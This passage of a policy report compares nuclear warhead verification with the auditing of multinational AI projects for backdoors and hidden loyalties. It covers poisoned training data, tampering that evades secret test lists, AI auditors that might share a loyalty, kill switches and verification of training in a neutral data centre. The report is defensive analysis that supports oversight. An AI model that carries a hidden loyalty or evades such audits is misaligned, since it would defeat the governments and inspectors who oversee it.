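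A dishonest host could prepare detectors to suit the fake instead. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which prepared set of detectors goes with which object, and one of the objects is the reference warhead. Say there are nine fakes and one genuine reference. The host's best plan is to prepare nine sets for the fakes and one for the reference, and hope that the inspector puts the honest set with the reference. The chance of that is one in ten. If the inspector puts it anywhere else, at least one total should be wrong, though Philippe and colleagues allow a 10% chance that the measurement misses it. The host therefore gets away with cheating with a probability of

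0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

If the inspector repeats the test independently, this falls to about 0.04. A mismatched total also reveals something about the objects, so a host who is caught may lose some secrets, which may further deter cheating.

The team tested the method on arrangements of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes. An identical arrangement gave the expected flat result, and three of the four altered ones stood out clearly. The fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was borderline and would have needed more testing. The experiment confirmed that the arithmetic works with real neutrons, although the cubes were not a realistic substitute for a warhead.

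### New START's checks and a test for tampering

The equipment that Washington and Moscow actually agreed to use on each other's weapons was much cruder. The New START treaty, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, allowed inspectors to use only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object on a missile or bomber was not nuclear. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules. If the inspectors provided the equipment, they had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could examine it for up to eight hours and partly take it apart, with the inspectors present. Between inspections, the equipment stayed in a building that the host controlled.

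These rules favoured certification. To authenticate the counters, inspectors mostly checked that they responded to a known neutron source. This test would expose a broken detector, but the inspectors did little or nothing to check the software for tampering. The two governments could accept this because the measurements were so simple. A device that measured warheads directly would need much stricter checks, but New START expired in February 2026, so there is now no treaty to include them in.

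Vavrek and colleagues propose a test for equipment that has spent time in the host's hands:

1. Before handing the device over, the inspector runs it on a long list of random settings, keeps the list secret and records the results.
2. The host examines the device, and may tamper with it.
3. Both sides use it for the inspection.
4. The inspector gets it back at once, runs the same list again and compares the results.

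Radioactive decay is random, so even an untampered device won't give identical results, and the inspector needs a statistical test to decide how large a difference is suspicious. The researchers tried the method on two kinds of simulated tampering, with 100 settings each. In the first, the device overstated its readings by 10%, but only during the hour of the inspection, so that the host could hold back a tenth of the material. The device's clock was one of the settings on the secret list, and 38 of the 100 comparisons raised an alarm, compared with none when nobody had tampered with the device.

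In the second, the device adjusted its readings whenever the total looked wrong. This raised 70 alarms. But the researchers had to double the threshold to allow for the detector's natural drift, probably caused by changes in its surroundings. Even then, a device that did not adjust its readings produced one false alarm.

The test can miss tampering that depends on conditions outside the secret list, a weakness AI auditors would recognise. The list happened to cover the conditions that triggered both kinds of tampering. Vavrek and colleagues tested the device with caesium, and they point out that a cleverer host could make it misbehave only when it detected plutonium or weapons-grade uranium. They compare this with Volkswagen's emissions software. Testing with plutonium as well would be harder and more expensive, and the inspector would still have to guess what else might trigger misbehaviour.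 The method may also be of limited use for information barriers, which have few settings to vary and show little more than pass or fail.

A company that buys access to an AI model over the internet could do something similar. It could ask the model a secret list of questions on the first day and repeat them every month. A change in the pattern of answers would suggest that the supplier had changed the model, and the company would then have to find out whether this was an ordinary update. This method would probably miss a backdoor with a narrow trigger, and it would not detect one that was there on the first day.

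### Why an AI model is harder to check than a warhead detector

Proposals for inspecting AI development raise the same two fears. A developer that lets foreign inspectors run auditing software on its computers will want to certify that the software can't copy the weights, and the inspectors will want to authenticate the software to make sure the developer hasn't altered it to hide something. Much of the nuclear experience applies directly here. The two sides can design the equipment together, keep it as simple as the job allows, publish the design, and choose at random which copies to take apart. They should also agree beforehand who may test what, since even the Americans and the British quarrelled about this.

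Kütt and Glaser can ask people to trust a processor because others have mapped all of its 4,237 transistors. Nobody has a similar diagram of what an AI model's weights should be, and a model with a trillion weights has more than 200 million for each transistor in that processor. A much simpler model would be easier to check but would lack the abilities people want.

The golden copy method also works less well for AI models. A warhead on a missile is probably genuine because its owner needs it to work, but a model with a backdoor still works, and its owner may have planted the backdoor. Comparing a randomly chosen running copy with the others wouldn't help, because they would all share the backdoor. To get an independent reference, somebody would have to retrain the model on data that everyone had checked.

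Sampling also works better for plutonium than for training data. The Trilateral Initiative's experts assumed that a country would have to withdraw about 1% of the monitored stock for the cheating to matter strategically, and they used that figure to decide how many containers to check. An attacker who poisons training data can tamper with a far smaller share. In the dataset of 87 billion documents considered earlier, 250 malicious ones would be about one in 350 million.

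Warhead inspectors also have an advantage over people who audit a model for backdoors, who are always trying to confirm an absence. Inspectors can check that nuclear material is present, which the National Nuclear Security Administration describes as the most straightforward kind of measurement. A strong enough signal is evidence that the material is there. Confirming that a container is empty is harder, because someone may have added shielding that blocks the signal.

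Joint design may be the most useful of these methods for a multinational AI project, if it starts early enough. Britain and Norway agreed on their device's design before either built one, so neither had to accept a finished device from the other. The members of an AI project could likewise agree on the training code, the data and the source of the random numbers before training began, and each keep a copy. A country that joined after training would be like an inspector who first sees the container after it is sealed.

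## Proposed multinational AI projects: what their rules would prevent

Several groups have drafted rules for a multinational AI project in enough detail to show what its members could inspect and when. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Its members would be Canada and European countries, including Britain and Switzerland. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and a lot of computing power but cannot alone keep up with the United States or China.

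Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project that the United States would lead. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote it, calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He presents the design as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

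| | CERN for AI | Bridge powers' partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains the model | Its own staff for sensitive work, partner institutions for much of the rest | Staff at a few core facilities, with computing spread among the members | One or more contractors, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind |
| Who sees the data and code | Staff, partners on less sensitive work, and two expert boards as far as their audits go | The founders would decide; members would share research findings | The contractor; the draft treaty gives members no explicit right to see them |
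| Who may change the model | Research teams under an executive director | The founders would decide | The contractor, within limits set by the members |
| What the rules do about hidden loyalties | Nothing specific | They guard against foreign suppliers of computing, but not against members | They forbid loyalty to one country or person, but set out no audit |

### Two projects without the United States

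CERN for AI has the most elaborate oversight of the three. Member governments would sit on its main board, with votes weighted partly by their investment. They would appoint the executive director and the first members of two independent expert boards. One would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and publish part of its findings, free of management's influence. The other would audit the laboratory's safety and security measures.

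Petropoulos and colleagues want the mission audits to cover strategic questions rather than daily operations, because they think auditing too many details has slowed other public institutions. But someone planting a backdoor would do it in daily operations, perhaps in one batch of training data. The executive director could also dismiss the director of security, which would make security a weaker check on the executive director.

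Outsiders would see less of the laboratory's models as they became more powerful. The laboratory would publish its early models, license the weights of riskier ones to selected companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own servers. Its most sensitive research would involve very little outside collaboration. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they mean that the fewest people could inspect the models that somebody would most want to control. But the design would protect whistleblowers, and a research team that hid information without a security reason could lose its programme. At least a quarter of the laboratory's resources would go to basic research, including work on what happens inside AI models, which might give auditors better tools.

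Abecassis and colleagues come closer to addressing hidden overrides. They argue that countries relying on American or Chinese AI are vulnerable because the supplier could copy their data, cut off their access or build its own values into the model. In a note, they add that a foreign company that provides the computers could insert vulnerabilities or manipulate the model's behaviour. They therefore want the partnership to use as few foreign-owned computers as possible. They do not apply this reasoning to the partnership's own members, although a member that hosted a core facility would have the same physical access as the foreign company. The partnership's chips would also still be largely American.

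One technique they mention, federated learning, could make inspection harder. French and British institutions are working on it together. Each country trains the shared model on its own computers and data, and sends back only the resulting changes in the weights. This protects each country's secrets, but it also prevents the other members of a joint project from searching that country's data for poison.

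### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15%. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive 10%, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, and companies would have no vote.

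Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include choosing the contractor, setting limits on the AI's goals and releasing a model.

The requirement for six founders matters more than it may seem to. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the United States would hold

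52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%

of them, slightly more than two-thirds. The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix mentions only the two-thirds vote and leaves out the founders' agreement. Under that text, the United States might eventually be able to make even the major decisions alone.

Inspecting the training data is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States alone could probably refuse an inspection. The other founders would have some leverage, because under the fuller rule any four of them could block a model's release until they had seen how the contractor made it. But they could use it only after most of the training was over, when the contractor might already be using the model to write code for its successor.

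The original Intelsat gave its members more access to technology than MacAskill's draft treaty would. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim agreements of 1964, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, so at least some European countries had to agree. After 60 days without agreement, the extra requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not block them permanently. Members also had free access to all inventions and technical data. MacAskill's draft treaty adopts the weighted votes but not this right. The extra benefits it lists for member countries are a share of the profits, influence over decisions and permission to buy advanced chips.

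### Split weights and kill switches

MacAskill's main worry is that the United States might seize the project once it had produced AGI. To prevent this, the project would encrypt the model's weights, if technically feasible, and give each founder a part. Nobody could decrypt the weights unless six of the nine founders agreed.

Secret sharing, a standard cryptographic technique, could do this for the key that decrypts the weights. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. Somebody draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 4 at each step, so its height is 11 after one step, 15 after two and 19 after three. Each country gets one of these three points. Any two countries can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. One country alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through its point could have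 started at any height. To require six countries out of nine, the same method uses a curve that takes six points to determine. In practice the numbers are enormous. Either somebody trustworthy has to create the key and destroy the original after sharing it out, or the countries have to generate it together.

This encryption would protect a stored model well. Even if American troops took over every data centre in the United States, they could not decrypt a stored copy without the help of five other founders. But the contractor needs readable weights during training, because the training program changes them at every step. Running the model also requires decrypted weights, and half of the computers would be in the United States. The encrypted file would also contain any loyalty planted during training, so six honest founders who combined their parts of the key to run the model would be running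 it with that loyalty intact.

The kill switches in MacAskill's proposal would also protect against a seizure, because leaders of every founding country could use them to shut down the data centres. The switches would be a term of the treaty, unlike the hidden override that some Europeans feared was in the F-35. All the members would know that the switches exist, who can use them and what they do, so they would not be backdoors. Members could also test them, practise using them and agree on when to use them.

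But a founder would press the switch only if it noticed something wrong, and a secretly loyal model might show no sign of its loyalty. Shutting down the data centres would not affect copies of the model elsewhere. The United States would control the buildings holding half the switches, so the other founders would need inspectors to check that nobody had disconnected them. MacAskill also leaves open whether one founder could shut the project down alone. If so, any of nine governments could halt it over an unrelated quarrel. If several had to agree, an emergency shutdown would be slower.

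The only rule aimed at loyalty concerns the model spec, a document that describes how the AI should behave and guides its training. MacAskill says the members should set limits that stop the AI from "being loyal to any single country or any single person". This would keep the members from openly voting for an AI that favoured one of them, but someone who wanted to give the AI a secret loyalty would change the training without changing the document. To count as "safe" under the draft treaty, a model must be tested extensively for loss of control and for help with catastrophic plots such as making biological weapons. The definition does not require tests for secret loyalties.

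Under the treaty, a member that wanted to train its own model with more than 10²⁷ calculations would need permission and would have to let the project verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The treaty has no similar clause that lets members check the project's own training.

### Who could check a project with no rivals

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar raise an objection to putting all frontier AI development into one project. They think skill in AI research helps both to plant a secret loyalty and to find one, so a project far ahead of everyone else would know more about both than any outside auditor. It could audit itself, but it would probably use its own AI systems for much of the work, and those systems might share the loyalty they were supposed to find.

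Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments have rival companies' models check each other, but this works only if several projects are about equally capable. With a single supplier, governments would have no comparable model to use as a monitor, and a hidden loyalty planted once could reach every ministry and weapon that used the supplier's AI.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had mainly an American project in mind, but the objection also applies to Intelsat for AGI, because MacAskill wants that project to have a monopoly. Members would stop training frontier models elsewhere, and the project's training runs would be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Eight founders might jointly own the world's best model and have no other model good enough to check it with. After a few years, they might also lack people who knew how to build one.

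If either CERN for AI or the bridge powers' partnership caught up with the leaders, the world would have one more independent source of AI for checking American and Chinese models. Abecassis and colleagues think the partnership could reach the frontier, though they expect the cost of a leading training run to rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. A project that fell behind would be less useful for auditing, but its model would still be unlikely to share a loyalty planted in an American one.

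MacAskill's case for a monopoly is partly a reply to this objection. A project with no close rivals could stop for several months at a dangerous moment, and its members could use that time for a thorough audit, which companies in a race are under pressure to skip. He also expects democratic governments to insist on checks and balances, because each will fear that another might use the project against it. This is plausible, but his draft treaty contains no right to inspect the training, so governments would have to secure better terms in the real negotiations.

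Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project could slow the race, spend more on safety and protect its model weights better. They would still avoid one unless other risks made it necessary. If governments did create one, they would want courts, legislatures and ideally allied nations to oversee it, and several organisations to sell access to its models. They would also give independent auditors the project's strongest AI research tools to help them keep up. The auditors would then have to consider whether the tools themselves were loyal to somebody. Models from before the project began would reduce that worry, but would also be less helpful.

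Another reply is to build more checks into the project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that an American government project have a board of technical experts with legal power to stop a new training run. One team would measure risks and a separate team would manage them, and staff who disagreed with a decision could raise their objections through a channel that had to resolve them. These measures would help most while people did the work, since anyone who noticed something odd in the data would have somewhere to report it. They would help less once AI systems did most of the research. The overseers would also all answer to one government, so they would do little to reassure other countries.

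The case for rival projects also has a weakness, because rivals rarely let each other see their training data. They can compare only how their models behave, and these comparisons can miss narrow loyalties. A consortium could give experts from several countries access to the data, the weights and the code. Davidson and colleagues recommend also giving auditors the code that generated the training data, the full history of changes to that code, and the logs. A joint project that allowed all this might be easier to check than a handful of secretive companies, if its inspectors were skilled enough to use the access.

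### More insiders and more checkers

A larger membership brings in more people who might tamper with the model and more people who might catch them. Some assumed figures show how the two effects compare. Suppose that a project has ten members, and that each has a 2% chance of bringing in a hostile insider who succeeds in planting something. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one such insider is

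1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

compared with 2% for a country working alone. Now suppose that the members run four checks on the model, and that each check catches half of the planted loyalties. If the checks are independent, a loyalty has one chance in 16 of escaping all four, and the chance that the project ends up with an undetected one is

18% ÷ 16 ≈ 1%

But if all four checks share one blind spot, they catch the same half and miss the same half, so the last three add nothing:

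18% ÷ 2 = 9%

The ten countries do better than one country working alone without checks if their checks are independent, but more than four times worse if the checks share the blind spot. The true result would probably lie somewhere between. If every check missed the same one in five loyalties and the four checks were independent for the rest, the chance that a loyalty remained would be about 4.6%. Adding more checks of the same kind could never bring that chance below 3.7%, so the members would gain more from one quite different check than from ten similar ones.

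Checks by different countries can all miss the same backdoor. Four countries may examine the same copy of the training data, from which the host has removed the poisoned documents. They may also all use the same company's AI as their auditor. Davidson and colleagues similarly warn armies that buy from several suppliers that all of those suppliers may have designed their systems with AI from one project.

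The figures also depend on who can alter the model. If ten countries can read everything but only one can change anything, the chance that a hostile insider has the power to act goes back to 2%, and four independent checks reduce it to about 0.1%. The one country that can make changes would probably be the host, and a host government has stronger motives than most. If its chance of planting a backdoor were 20% instead of 2%, the four checks would still reduce it to a little over 1%. A project therefore gains a lot by letting more countries read the model than change it, as long as the readers see the same data that the writers use.

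All of this optimistically assumes that a check can catch half of the planted loyalties. In Lamerton and Roger's study, auditors who used only the model's answers found nothing until they knew whom the model had been made to favor.

### What states could verify about each other

The checks are useful only if each country believes that the others are showing it the real data and the real model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assessed which AI agreements states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. It made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could train large models in many small data centres and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work.

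| What the agreement covers | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or specialised chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
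| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues argue that members who pool resources in a joint institution can generally see whether it is misusing them. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries set up in the 1950s and which touched on vital national interests. Members of a multinational AI project could likewise count its chips and track its spending. But to learn whether the host had trained on undeclared data, they would have to verify a computation, which Harack and colleagues thought impossible in 2025 but likely to become possible within a few years.

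Their method resembles the sealed box that nuclear inspectors use, on the scale of a data centre:

1. While the developer trains or runs a model, trusted hardware produces fingerprints of the code, data and weights involved.
2. The countries jointly build and guard a neutral data centre in which none of them can read the others' information.
3. The developer sends its code, data and weights there in encrypted form, and the inspecting country sends its own secret tests.
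4. The neutral centre confirms that the material matches the fingerprints, runs the tests and releases only the results.

The hardware in the first step could be the attestation feature that some AI chips already have. This would be the quickest solution, but inspectors cannot fully examine a finished chip without destroying it. The alternative is to put separate devices on the network cables to record everything that passes between the computers. These devices could be much simpler, so rival countries could manufacture them together in older factories, perhaps after several months of focused work. Harack and colleagues say the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale are still unknown. They suggest using both, because an attacker would then have to defeat two systems that rely on different things, and the systems would be less likely to share a blind spot.

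Even a perfect system of this kind would reveal only the backdoors that its tests could find. It would be most useful for tests that need the complete training data, because the fingerprints would show whether the developer had left anything out.

Harack and colleagues do not predict that any of this will happen. They write that AI computations will remain largely unverifiable without political will. They also list unfinished basic research, including how to protect the neutral data centre from every country involved.

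### Whether inspection should come first

Some advocates of an AI treaty think governments should first agree on limits that no developer may cross, then create an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA, and consider a joint AI laboratory later, if at all. They argue that enforcement is scarcer than research, and that a new laboratory would probably become one more competitor, and a slow one. Treaties have often developed in this order. For example, governments agreed on the principle of protecting the ozone layer first and strengthened the detailed controls later.

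Setting up an inspection agency before starting a shared project has a clear advantage in guarding against hidden overrides. The agency could train staff, test equipment and settle disputes over who may examine what before a valuable model was at stake, and while every country could still refuse to join the project.

If inspectors need several years to learn how to verify a training run, a government that waits for them may have to use foreign AI in the meantime, without being able to see how it was trained. Inspectors who have never built a large model may also be poor at finding what is wrong with one. A joint project would give them practice and full access to at least one model.

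Governments could start the project and its inspections together by writing inspection rights into the founding agreement and beginning training only when the inspectors were ready. They could also test the inspectors. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects appoint a team to test their defences by trying to plant secret loyalties under realistic conditions. In a multinational project, experts from one country could do this with a test model, and inspectors from another could look for the result. If the inspectors missed most of the planted loyalties, the members would know that a clean report on the real model was weak evidence that it had none.
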